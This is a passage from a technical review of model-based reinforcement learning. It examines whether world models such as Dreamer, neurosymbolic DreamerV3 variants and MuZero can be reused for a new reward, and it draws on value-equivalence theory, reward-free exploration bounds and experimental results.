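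The Minecraft agent learned 20 tasks together, so we can't infer from its results how much work it would take to add another. Judging from the design, adding one would require labels for the new reward, some training of the reward output, and another round of imagination training. The labels for the 20 tasks came from events the dataset already recorded, such as a player obtaining an item, but there is no such event for a goal like "build a symmetrical house".

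The policy is less neutral between goals than the world model. In the third phase, a penalty keeps it close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy so that it behaves reasonably. This is sensible protection against exploiting the model's errors. But if the recorded players never pursued the new goal, the recordings contain nothing suitable to imitate, and the penalty would pull the policy towards what the players did for other reasons.

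### A reward that depends only on named properties

Dreamer 4 still learns its rewards from labels. Tamassia and colleagues wanted to let the user write a new reward directly, so they added to DreamerV3 the layer of readable properties described in the PlaNet section. They call the result a neurosymbolic world model because it combines a neural network with explicit symbols. To swap the reward, the user rewrites only the function that computes it from the properties, and the network that predicts the properties stays the same. The continue predictor also uses a function of the properties, so the user can change when an episode ends to match the new goal.

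Their example is a grid where the properties are the agent's column and row. Suppose the old goal is column 6, row 2, and after an imagined action the network gives a probability of 0.9 to column 6 and 0.8 to row 2. The predicted reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the user moves the goal to column 2, row 6, the network's output for the same imagined state doesn't change, but the new reward function uses different probabilities from it, perhaps 0.02 for column 2 and 0.05 for row 6. The predicted reward falls to 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. A planner can use the new reward immediately, without retraining any network. In a continuous space, the predicted reward is the probability that the agent is inside a target area, rather than on a single square.

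Multiplying the two probabilities treats column and row as independent, which can give the wrong answer. If the model's prediction is split evenly between (6, 2) and (2, 6), the network will give a probability of 0.5 to each of columns 2 and 6, and to each of rows 2 and 6. Multiplying them assigns a probability of 0.25 to (2, 2), where the agent certainly isn't. A planner sent to (2, 2) might therefore steer towards states where the model is uncertain in this way, instead of towards the goal.

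The properties don't have to describe the whole state. In the grid worlds, the agent can only turn or move forward, so it can't choose an action without knowing which way it is facing. This direction isn't among the named properties because the reward doesn't depend on it, but the latent state can still contain it.

### Five worlds and three levels of supervision

Tamassia and colleagues used five environments: two flat four-room mazes, one small and one large, two 3D versions in which the agent sees only what is in front of it, and Sokoban. The two 3D mazes differ in how far the agent moves per step and in the size of the goal area. Every agent trained on one goal. In the mazes, the training goal was the centre of the top-right room and the new goal was the centre of the bottom-left room. In Sokoban, the new goal was a different set of targets for the boxes. They trained each agent three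 times to account for chance.

They also varied how much help the network got in learning the properties:

- **Full supervision:** the true properties for every state the agent visited.
- **Partial supervision:** the true properties only in a few places.
- **No supervision:** nothing but the reward of the original task.

Without supervision, the properties can end up meaningless. The network only has to tell the goal from everything else to predict the original reward, so it could label all the other squares as column 1. A new reward written for column 1 would then apply almost everywhere. The unsupervised version therefore couldn't take a written reward and had to learn from relabelled data, like ordinary DreamerV3.

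Partial supervision requires less than full supervision, but the researchers knew where the new goals would be when they chose what to label. They labelled the centres of the four rooms, which included the new goal. In Sokoban, they labelled the states with all the boxes on either the old targets or the new ones. In practice, an owner would have to guess the new goals, so the partial results show what happens when that guess is right.

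### Searching for the new goal

The first test used tree search with the new reward and no further training. Each environment had three starting points, with increasing distance from the new goal or, in Sokoban, an increasing number of boxes to move. Each entry below is the share of nine episodes that succeeded.

| Environment | Supervision | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flat maze | Full | 100% | 100% | 100% |
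| | Partial | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Large flat maze | Full | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| | Partial | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Small 3D maze | Full | 78% | 100% | 67% |
| | Partial | 89% | 100% | 67% |
| Large 3D maze | Full | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| | Partial | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Sokoban | Full | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| | Partial | 100% | 100% | 67% |

With full supervision, the model's overall success rate was 75.6%, compared with 79.3% for the perfect simulator. The standard error on the model's rate is nearly 4 percentage points because there were only 135 episodes, so the test can't distinguish the two. This is a strong result for the swap, because the reward had moved to a place where the agent had never received any, and the search still did about as well with the model's predictions as with the perfect simulator.

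Success fell quickly with distance, which the overall figure does not show. With full supervision, the search solved 93% of easy episodes, 82% of medium ones and 51% of hard ones. Without a value function to guide it, the search also found inefficient plans for many of the hard episodes it solved. Its successful plans for hard episodes averaged 72.5 steps more than the shortest solution in Sokoban and 33 more in the large flat maze.

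The large 3D maze is the clearest case. Each move covers half the distance of a move in the small maze, so reaching the goal takes more decisions. Even with full supervision, the search succeeded in only 9 of 27 episodes. A larger search budget might help, but Tamassia and colleagues note that searching with a learned model is slow without value estimates.

### Training a new actor instead

In the second test, the researchers kept the supervised models' dynamics frozen and trained a new actor and critic in imagination. With full supervision, this worked quickly even in the large 3D maze. With partial supervision, only that maze caused problems.

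Training succeeded where search had failed, with the same kind of model and the same reward, because imagination training starts from states all over the agent's memory, and some of them are close to the new goal. Search can start only from where the agent is. The critic first learns that a reward is near in the states close to the goal. Trajectories from further away can then end in states to which the critic already assigns a high value, so information about the reward spreads outwards through the maze. Dreamer is slower to redirect than PlaNet because it needs a new policy, but training that policy also overcomes the short horizon.

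This depends on having memories near the new goal. The agents in these experiments began each episode at a random position, and in three of the five environments they started training with an exploration phase. A robot that always starts next to its charger would have much less useful memories.

### Is the comparison with DreamerV3 fair?

Ordinary DreamerV3 adapted from relabelled data only in the small flat maze. This seems to contradict the ablation, because a mostly goal-neutral latent state should be able to support a second goal in a simple maze. One explanation is that in two of the environments where it failed to adapt, the large flat maze and Sokoban, DreamerV3 had never reliably learned the original task.

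This explains less than it seems to, because the unsupervised neurosymbolic model failed at the original task in the same two environments. That model, which used the same relabelling method without any labels for the properties, adapted in four of the five environments, so it adapted in at least one where it had failed at the original task. DreamerV3 also failed to adapt in both 3D mazes, even though it had learned the original task there.

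The form of the reward predictor may be part of the explanation. The new goal is a single square or a small area, so nearly all of the relabelled rewards are 0. DreamerV3's ordinary reward predictor has to learn the rare exceptions from the latent state, with no built-in structure for location. The neurosymbolic version has that structure, with one distribution for the column, one for the row, and a reward where they meet, although the numbers it learns may not match the actual coordinates. This is speculation, but if it is right, relabelling failed because the reward was hard to fit, not because the dynamics were tied to the old goal.

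The supervised models had a larger advantage in that they received the true coordinates throughout training, while DreamerV3 never did. These labels also made the original task easier to learn. In a further experiment, the supervised models did just as well when reconstruction errors no longer shaped the latent state, while DreamerV3 failed badly, so the labels were a strong training signal by themselves. A more informative comparison would train DreamerV3 to predict the same coordinates but leave its reward predictor unchanged. If it then adapted from relabelled data, the supervised models' success would be mostly due to the labels rather than the replaceable reward function.

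Tamassia and colleagues also didn't test DreamerV3 with tree search. They left it out of the first test because it can't use a new reward without some training. That is true, but fitting a reward predictor to relabelled data takes little training, and the same tree search could then have used that predictor. This comparison would have shown whether the problem lay in DreamerV3's reward predictor or its new actor.

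The method's drawback is that goals can refer only to a fixed list of properties. In Sokoban, the list contains only the positions of the boxes, so the user can ask for the boxes to go anywhere but can't ask for the agent to stand in a corner. The method suits an owner who can say in advance which properties future goals will involve. Plan2Explore had more success relabelling with Dreamer after collecting its data by exploration, so these results don't rule out that approach.

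### When the actor is the problem

Another experiment suggests that the actor is partly responsible. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained a small DreamerV3 agent on four grid tasks in sequence. The agent kept all its old experience in memory, but its return on one of the earlier tasks collapsed every time, to between 0.25 and 0.51. Nijjer then examined each part of the agent to find which had forgotten the task.

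Only the actor had lost the skill, and the rest of the agent still contained everything needed to relearn it. The reward predictor separated successful steps from unrewarded ones as well at the end as it had right after learning the task. The critic still gave high values to the task's states, and the continue predictor still identified the ends of episodes.

Nijjer froze the world model and tried to restore the skill by training in imagination, without any new experience. DreamerV3's normal training failed in all three runs. In one, the return rose to 0.84 and then fell back to 0.38. In another, it dropped to zero, and performance on another task also fell. A simpler method, which worked in all three runs, was to generate imagined trajectories, score them with the reward predictor and critic, and train the actor to copy the highest-scoring quarter. This took between 2,000 and 7,500 updates.

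In one of the tasks, an episode lasts about 10 steps, but an imagined trajectory lasts 15. Nearly all the imagined episodes therefore ended before the trajectory did, and a naive score kept counting predicted rewards after the end. An owner who swaps the reward but neglects the continue predictor could make the same mistake.

These tasks have different layouts, so moving between them changes more than the reward. The experiment is also small, with three runs and simple grids. Still, it offers another explanation for DreamerV3's failures in the mazes. The world model and the reward predictor may have been good enough, but the actor may have failed to learn from them.

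That can't be the full explanation, since the supervised neurosymbolic models also had an actor and a critic trained in a frozen world model, and they succeeded. But their actor and critic were new and their reward function was exact, while Nijjer retrained an actor that had already drifted. Copying the best imagined trajectories, with a new actor and a relabelled reward predictor, would take little compute and would show how much of DreamerV3's trouble with new goals comes from the last step of the swap.

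## Why a model can be right for one reward and wrong for another

Unlike Dreamer's world model, a model that learns only what planning for one reward requires isn't trained to keep any other information. Such a model can be exactly right for the old reward and still send the agent to the wrong place for a new one, even when the new reward is correct.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a model can get wrong without affecting the plan. They start from the Bellman operator, the basic update in planning. For a policy π, it takes any function v that gives each state a number, and returns a new function:

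(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)],

where A is the action that the policy picks and S′ is the next state. The new number for a state is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted old number of the state where the agent ends up. Planners apply this update repeatedly until the numbers stop changing, which gives the value function. In the four-room house, with a policy that always moves towards the charger and v = 0 everywhere, this takes three updates: the first finds the value of the hall, the second that of the living room, and the third that of the bedroom.

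A model here means a reward function together with transition probabilities, so each model has its own Bellman operators. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results with either model.

### How the wrong models drop out

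Adding a policy or function to the sets can rule out more wrong models but never the true one, so the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets grow. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left. A function that is 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else shows why. Its expected value after an action is the probability of landing in that state, so a model that is right for every function of this kind has every transition probability right.

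Far fewer functions are enough, because expectation is linear. If a model gives the right expected values for v₁ and v₂, it also gives the right one for 2v₁ + 3v₂. The same is true of any function in the span of the covered functions, meaning any weighted sum of them. Fewer policies are enough too, since every policy is a mixture of actions in each state. A model that is right for one policy per action (always take action 1, always take action 2, and so on) is right for every policy.

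The old model is therefore safe to use with a new reward if planning for that reward only uses functions in the span of the old ones. Doubling the reward for the charger meets this condition, but rewarding a different room may not.

### Three rooms

Suppose an agent in a start state can take action 1, 2 or 3, which lead to rooms A, B and C respectively, and it stays in whichever room it enters. Being in A is worth 1, and being anywhere else is worth 0. A model that wrongly predicts that action 2 leads to C and action 3 leads to B is still value equivalent to the true environment for these values and every policy, because the two rooms it swaps are worth the same.

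Then someone moves the reward to B, and tells the planner so correctly. With γ = 0.9, the actions look like this:

| Action | Really leads to | Model predicts | Predicted worth, reward in A | Predicted worth, reward in B | True worth, reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Planning with the model leads to action 3, which earns nothing. No test on the old goal would have revealed the problem, since the agent chose action 1 and got the full reward every time.

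A neural network could just as well give rooms B and C the same latent state, something like "worthless room", instead of exchanging them. That model would also be equivalent for the old reward, but no new reward predictor could separate B from C, however much relabelled data it had.

### Counting what is left

Grimm and colleagues also bounded the size of the equivalent class. With a known reward, m suitably independent policies and k linearly independent functions, its dimension is at most

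|S|(|S||A| − mk),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The dimension is roughly how many numbers in the model one could still change independently.

The example has 4 states and 3 actions, so a model consists of 12 probability distributions over 4 states. These 48 numbers have 36 free dimensions because each distribution must sum to one. With m = 3, which is enough to cover all policies, the bound is 36 for one function, 24 for two, 12 for three and 0 for four.

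The first function appears to have no effect because the proof starts from all 48 numbers and ignores that probabilities sum to one. Any model whose probabilities sum to one is already right about the function that equals 1 in every state, even before training. The function for room A therefore counts as the second function, and the bound of 24 already applies to it. Even 24 is too high, because probabilities also can't be negative. If the true probability of reaching A is 1, the other three must all be 0. A count by hand over the 12 distributions gives 16 dimensions.

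For a reward swap, though, which functions the model has covered matters more than how many. The constant function, the one for the start state and the one for A are independent, but a model that exchanges B and C can satisfy all three. Any single function that gives B and C different numbers would rule out the exchange.

### The case for leaving things out

Grimm and colleagues argue for value equivalence on the grounds that a model of limited size can't represent everything, so it should use its capacity for what planning needs. The usual alternative, maximum likelihood, fits the observed transitions as closely as possible without giving priority to the parts of the environment that matter more for the task.

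Their smallest example has three states. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. From state 1, action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and action b with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering state 1, so it should choose a. But the model is too simple to represent both actions accurately. It always has to give states 1 and 3 equal probability, which is correct for b but not for a.

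Maximum likelihood gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for action a, and gets action b exactly right. An agent using this model wrongly chooses b. Training for value equivalence gives 0.5, 0 and 0.5 for action a, and also gets b right. These probabilities are badly wrong for state 2, but an agent using this model correctly chooses a.

Grimm and colleagues stop there, but the same numbers can be used to try a reward swap:

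| Reward for entering | Best action | Choice with maximum likelihood | Choice with value equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (the original) | a | b | a |
| State 2 | a | a | b |
| State 3 | b | b | a |

Of the three rewards, the value-equivalent model is right only for the one it was trained on, and the maximum-likelihood model is right only for the other two. This single hand-picked example doesn't show how often such a reversal happens, but it does show that the capacity argument and the swap problem have the same cause.

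The larger experiments support the capacity argument. Grimm and colleagues trained models of limited capacity on data collected with random actions in three tasks: moving through a four-room grid, catching a falling ball, and balancing a pole on a cart. Value equivalence generally produced better policies than maximum likelihood, especially when capacity was tightly limited. Every comparison used the reward the model was trained for.

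### Proper value equivalence

Requiring a model to match the environment's Bellman updates for all functions forces it to be perfect, which defeats the purpose. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore loosens the requirement. It compares the results of infinitely many Bellman updates instead of one. In that limit, the updates for each policy converge to its value function, whatever the starting function. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value function in the model as in the environment.

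Many wrong models can pass this test even when the set contains every policy, because their errors can cancel out over time. In a four-room grid, Grimm and colleagues found a model whose trajectories often moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow, but every policy still had the right value. They also proved that a model that passes the test can give arbitrary dynamics to any part of the state that doesn't affect value. If the robot's only reward is for reaching its charger, its model could predict that the laundry basket fills and empties at random.

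If a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the environment, but only for the reward that defined the value functions. The model that exchanges rooms B and C is properly value equivalent for every policy as long as the reward is in A. So training on more policies, even all of them, doesn't make a model safe for a new reward.

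### The link to MuZero

To train its model, MuZero runs it forward from a real state for K steps, using the actions that the agent actually took, and compares the predictions with what happened. In the simplified form that Grimm and colleagues analyse, the loss for the model is

Σ (Vₜ₊ₖ − v(zₖ))² + (rₜ₊ₖ − r̃(zₖ))², summed over k = 0, …, K.

Here zₖ is the latent state after k steps in the model, v and r̃ are the predicted value and reward, and r is the real reward. The target V is the sum of the next few real rewards and a later value estimate. Every term involves reward or value.

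Grimm and colleagues prove that the squared error in proper value equivalence for the agent's current policy is at most a constant times the expected loss, so reducing the loss lowers the limit on this error. The proof replaces MuZero's loss function with squared errors and assumes that the value estimates aren't far off in states the policy rarely visits. They acknowledge that they leave out many details.

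The result covers a single policy, but guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. One way to narrow this gap is to store past policies with their value functions and add a loss for them, which raised MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games. This widened the set of policies, but the reward stayed the same.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a further concern from Voelcker and colleagues (2025) that training a model only on value targets does nothing to keep it accurate once the policy drifts away from the one it trained on. A new reward calls for such a change in policy, usually a large one. A trained MuZero model may still be less narrow than the theory permits, so the measurements in the next section matter.

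### What several rewards reveal

If one reward leaves a model underdetermined, training on several should help. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, asked how many rewards are needed. They studied agents that learn action values (the expected return for each action in each state) for several goals without learning a model. They then looked for the transition model that best fits those values.

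In a deterministic world with finitely many states, one goal can be enough to determine where each action leads, provided that every state has a different value. If A, B and C were worth 1, 0.5 and 0.2, an action worth 0.5 before discounting would have to lead to B. Goals usually put a reward in one place and nothing elsewhere. They often fail to give every state a different value because two states at the same distance from the goal, such as rooms B and C, have the same value.

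Random transitions make this harder, because an action worth 0.5 might also lead to A with probability 0.375 and to C with probability 0.625. To rule out all such mixtures, the goals have to span the state space, so there must be at least as many goals as states. The bound above likewise reaches zero only when the number of functions equals the number of states.

Letcher and colleagues needed fewer goals in their experiments than this might suggest. One goal was enough to recover an almost perfect model of a deterministic four-room grid, four were enough when wind sometimes moved the agent, and 20 were enough when it could also be teleported. On the reacher arm, which has a continuous state space, they extracted the implicit model of an agent trained on only four target positions, then trained new policies inside that model to reach particular angular velocities. These policies were close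 to optimal, although none of the original goals had rewarded velocity.

That is encouraging for reward swaps, because it suggests a few varied goals can teach an agent much more about its environment than those goals require. This is probably because the arm's position depends on its velocity a moment earlier, so an agent has to track velocity to predict values for positions. The laundry basket has no such connection to the charger.

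Some recent planners deliberately use value equivalence with many goals. *VPFlow* (2026) learns a value function that takes the goal as an input, and treats two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if they have the same value for it. Rooms B and C would be interchangeable for goal A but not for goal B.

### A model for every reward

An owner who can't list the future goals needs a model that works for all of them. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first explores for some number of episodes without any reward, after which it can't collect more data. Someone then gives it any number of reward functions, which they can choose after looking at the data. For each one, the agent has to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible.

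Their method has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and use an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. Run policies picked at random from this collection, and record the transitions.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
4. When a real reward arrives, plan for it in the estimated model.

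Some states are so hard to reach that no method could collect enough data on them. Jin and colleagues showed that the agent can ignore these states, because no policy reaches them often enough for them to contribute much to its return. The data on the other states is good enough for the model to predict the return of every policy under every reward to within ε. This is close to proper value equivalence for all rewards at once, except that it allows a small error and measures value from the starting states.

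With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the method needs on the order of

H⁵S²A/ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε gets smaller. They also proved that every method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε². Learning for one known reward takes about H²SA/ε², so being ready for every reward costs an extra factor of S. In an environment with 100 states, that means roughly 100 times as many episodes.

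Part of the reason is coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the agent hasn't visited some state often enough, planning will fail for a reward function that puts all its weight on that state. But coverage alone doesn't explain the factor of S, since an agent with one unknown reward also has to explore.

The proof by Jin and colleagues points to a different reason. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of 100 rooms at random, and each button gives slightly different odds. For one known reward, the robot only has to estimate the average reward for each button. To prepare for any reward, it has to learn each button's odds for all 100 rooms, because some reward will favour exactly the rooms that one button makes slightly more likely. This takes about S times as much data for each lift, and the environment in the proof has about as many lifts as rooms.

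### Tighter bounds since 2020

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the gap between H⁵ and H² to the first step of the method, which learns to reach only one state at a time. Ménard and colleagues (2021) reduced the sample complexity to H³S²A/ε². Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, then proved that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, if the dynamics can differ from one time step to the next. The sample complexity for one known reward in that setting is H³SA/ε², so the extra factor of S is unavoidable.

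The answer did change for owners with a limited list of goals. Jin and colleagues had asked whether exploration needs fewer samples when the reward is fixed in advance but hidden, and it does. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) matched the sample complexity of a single known reward for hidden rewards from a list of moderate size, though only when ε is very small. Ridel and Cohen relaxed that condition, and Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, removed it when the agent knows all M rewards while it explores.

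| What the agent has to be ready for | Episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| One known reward | H³SA/ε² |
| M rewards known in advance | H³SA log M/ε² |
| Every possible reward | H³S²A/ε² |

With 100 states and M = 1,000 known rewards, log M is about 7, so the agent needs roughly 7 times as much data as it would for one reward, rather than 100 times as much. The full factor of S, the number of states, applies only once the number of rewards is exponential in S.

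This changes some of the older advice. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reward-free exploration becomes worthwhile at about S tasks. That is correct if the agent starts from scratch for each task. If it shares data between tasks, preparing for S known rewards takes far less data than preparing for every possible reward.

However, the bounds that need less data hold only if the list of rewards is fixed independently of the data. Jin and colleagues point out that in practice people often design rewards by trial and error, changing the reward when they see the agent do something wrong. A reward chosen this way depends on the data and might expose a weakness in the model, so only the guarantee that needs more data covers it.

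These results all assume a finite set of states that the agent can tell apart. A robot with a camera will hardly ever see the same image twice, so it could never visit every state. It has to generalise from the states it has seen, and the bounds don't cover how well a neural network will do that. Practical methods such as Plan2Explore have no comparable guarantee.

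## MuZero: the old goal in the value, the policy and the model

MuZero searches before every move, as PlaNet does, and uses a policy network and a value network, as Dreamer does. Its model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, not to reconstruct observations. Replacing only the reward can therefore leave the old goal in more parts of MuZero than of PlaNet or Dreamer.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which was developed from AlphaZero. AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level but needs their rules for its search. MuZero learns a model instead, and it matched AlphaZero in all three games. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041%, where 100% is the level of a human tester.

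### Three functions and three losses

The model consists of three functions:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Recent observations | A latent state |
| Dynamics | A latent state and an action | The next latent state, and the reward for the action |
| Prediction | A latent state | A policy prior and a value |

MuZero trains these functions together by running the model forward for five steps along stored play. The full loss, summed over the steps k, is

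L = Σ lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pₖ), plus a small penalty on large network weights.

The first two terms compare the predicted reward r with the real reward u, and the predicted value v with its target z. In Atari, the target combines the next few real rewards with the search's value estimate, and in board games it is the final result. The third term compares the policy prior p with π, the share of search visits that each action received.

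All three targets depend on the old goal. The simplified loss that Grimm and colleagues analysed leaves out the policy term, but this term matters for a swap because it trains the latent state to hold whatever helps predict the best move under the old goal. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies this kind of training in linear control problems and describes it as learning the dynamics implicitly, by predicting costs, values and actions at future steps.

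### How the search chooses an action

MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures from the current position. Each round of the search is a simulation:

1. Start from the current latent state and follow the tree, taking the action with the highest search score at each node.
2. On reaching an action that the search hasn't tried at that node, run the dynamics function once to get a reward and a new latent state. Run the prediction function once to get a value and a policy prior for that state.
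3. Add up the rewards along the path and the value at its end, with the usual discounts. Use the total to update Q, the average return of each action on the path.

After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action according to how often the search visited each one. The search score of an action a is

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where P(a) is the policy prior's probability for the action, N(a) is the number of visits it has had, and N is the number of visits to all the actions at that node. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, and an untried action starts with a Q of 0.

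The second term makes the search try promising actions early and then try others. As an action's visits increase, its bonus shrinks, and the search relies more on the returns it has found.

### Replacing only the reward output

Suppose someone overwrites the reward output of the dynamics function with a correct new reward and leaves everything else alone. The total in step 3 is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡv,

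where l is the length of the path. The new reward changes every r, but v is still a prediction of future reward under the old goal.

This matters most when the new goal is far away. Suppose the robot is in a long corridor, with its charger at the left end and the laundry at the right end, beyond the reach of any simulation. Every predicted reward is then 0, so the search can compare paths only by the old values at their ends. Those values rise towards the charger, so the robot drives there. PlaNet would also struggle to find the laundry, but it has no old values to steer the robot left.

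Board games are an even harder case. They give no reward until the game is over, so almost all the search's information about the goal comes from the value function. Replacing only the reward output would barely affect the opening moves in Go.

The end of an episode is harder to change than in Dreamer, because MuZero has no separate continue predictor. It learns to treat a final state as one that the agent never leaves, and the search can continue past it. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) shows this in a search tree for Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In one branch, the search continues after Black has won and gives White five in a row too, but the predicted value hardly changes. Across 500 games, the value predictions stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end.

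That is the right behaviour for Gomoku, since the game was over, but it means that later latent states still encode the result under the old rules. An owner who wants episodes to continue can at least replace the part of Dreamer that ends them, but with MuZero they have to retrain the dynamics and the values.

### An action that the search never tries

The policy prior can keep the search from finding the new goal even when that goal is only one step away. Suppose the robot can take action A, which served the old goal, or action B, which now earns the reward. After long training, the prior gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01. Assume both actions have the same Q so far, the first visit goes to A, and no random noise changes the prior.

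Since Q, c and N are the same for both actions, the search compares only P(a) / (1 + N(a)). This is 0.01 for B, which hasn't been visited, and 0.99 / (1 + N(A)) for A. The two are equal after 98 visits to A. If ties go to A, the search visits A again in simulation 99 and first tries B in simulation 100.

MuZero used 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in board games. With 50, the search would never try B, so it would never call the new reward function on it. With 800, it would first try B in simulation 100. If the reward there were high, Q(B) would rise and most of the remaining visits would go to B. If the reward were further away and Q stayed equal, B would get only 8 of the 800 visits.

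The assumption of equal Q is generous to B. B's Q starts at 0, while A's may be higher because of the old values. The search formula then gives these thresholds:

| A's lead in Q, on the scale from 0 to 1 | Visits to A before the search tries B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 0.1 | About 215 |
| 0.5 | About 1,600 |

A lead of 0.5 is therefore enough to keep B out of the search even with the board-game budget. Goals that need several unlikely actions in a row are even harder for the search to reach. If the path to the new reward starts with two actions that each have a prior of 0.01, and Q stays equal, the search needs about 10,000 simulations to try both in sequence.

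Two things reduce this effect. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior for the first action, which can make the search try B earlier there, but not deeper in the tree. The prior is also less extreme wherever the old goal didn't favour one action over another. The prior would therefore hinder the search less when the new goal mostly agrees with the old one than when it requires the opposite of what the policy learned to do.

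An owner could replace the prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. But the search would then spread its simulations over many action sequences. Atari games have up to 18 actions, and therefore up to 324 sequences of two actions, so 50 simulations can cover only a fraction of them.

The prior also holds part of what MuZero has learned about the rules. AlphaZero's search can use the rules to exclude illegal moves everywhere in its tree. MuZero excludes them only at the current position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy network having learned to avoid moves that never occur in play. With a uniform prior, the search would consider many illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. Even with the trained prior, Guei and colleagues found a few illegal moves in their Gomoku tree, and the latent states after them decoded into blurry boards.

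### Searching without the old networks

If the value function and the policy prior both encode the old goal, one option is to discard both and rely on the model during search. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of search to find out how good MuZero's model is, without introducing a new goal. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft in a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout.

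They first measured how well the models predict reward by running the same sequence of actions in the model and in the real environment and comparing the discounted total rewards. For the agents' own behaviour, the errors were close to zero over a step or two but grew with the horizon, even though no horizon exceeded the one used in training. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

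Next, they scored every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to strengthen during training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

They also used models from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, even though those policies pursued the same goal, only more skilfully. A policy for a new goal could easily differ even more from the one the agent had when the model was trained.

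To test the search itself, He et al. removed the value network and scored each leaf by taking random actions from there in the model and summing the predicted rewards. They compared this search with the trained policy prior and with a uniform one. With the uniform prior, it had some success in Cart Pole, but far less than the same search with the true simulator, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

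With the trained prior, the search did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than it could with the true simulator. In Breakout, it didn't beat the policy network.

This experiment varied the policy and kept the reward, so it did not test a reward swap. But someone who swaps the reward and discards the old value and policy networks is left with much the same search, which failed here in two of three environments even with the reward the model had learned from. A new reward is unlikely to make the search easier.

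However, random actions are a crude way to score a leaf because few random sequences land a spacecraft. A better planner might achieve more with the same model. He and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for agents that train with additional losses.

In the Cart Pole experiment, the trained policy prior guided the search towards good moves and also towards action sequences that the model predicted more accurately. This second effect protected the search from the model's errors. To reach a new goal, the owner has to weaken the prior, and so loses some of that protection just when the search is about to enter parts of the environment that the model predicts less accurately.

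Tamassia and colleagues also used tree search without a value function to pursue new goals, and had much more success than He and colleagues. However, they used a Dreamer-type model trained on images and coordinates, and many of their agents had explored first. All of these differences should help a model stay accurate away from the old policy, but the tasks were too different from those of He and colleagues to show which mattered most.

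### How much the search adds at test time

A reward swap in MuZero has to act through the search, because changing the reward output does not immediately affect the policy network. It therefore matters how much the search contributes after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues measured this on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, Sokoban, Go on a small board and three control tasks with simulated bodies.

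They trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes, and scored them so that 0% was an untrained agent and 100% was the full MuZero:

| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Only one step of lookahead in training, none at test time | 46.7% |
| Full search to choose actions in training | 66.7% |
| Full search to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and search at test time | 100% |

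An agent that trained with search but acted without it performed nearly as well as the full MuZero. In a separate comparison that left out Go, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, gained a lot from it. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. More simulations helped a little, up to about 100.

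By the end of training, the policy network has learned most of what the search found. In this respect, MuZero resembles Dreamer more than PlaNet.

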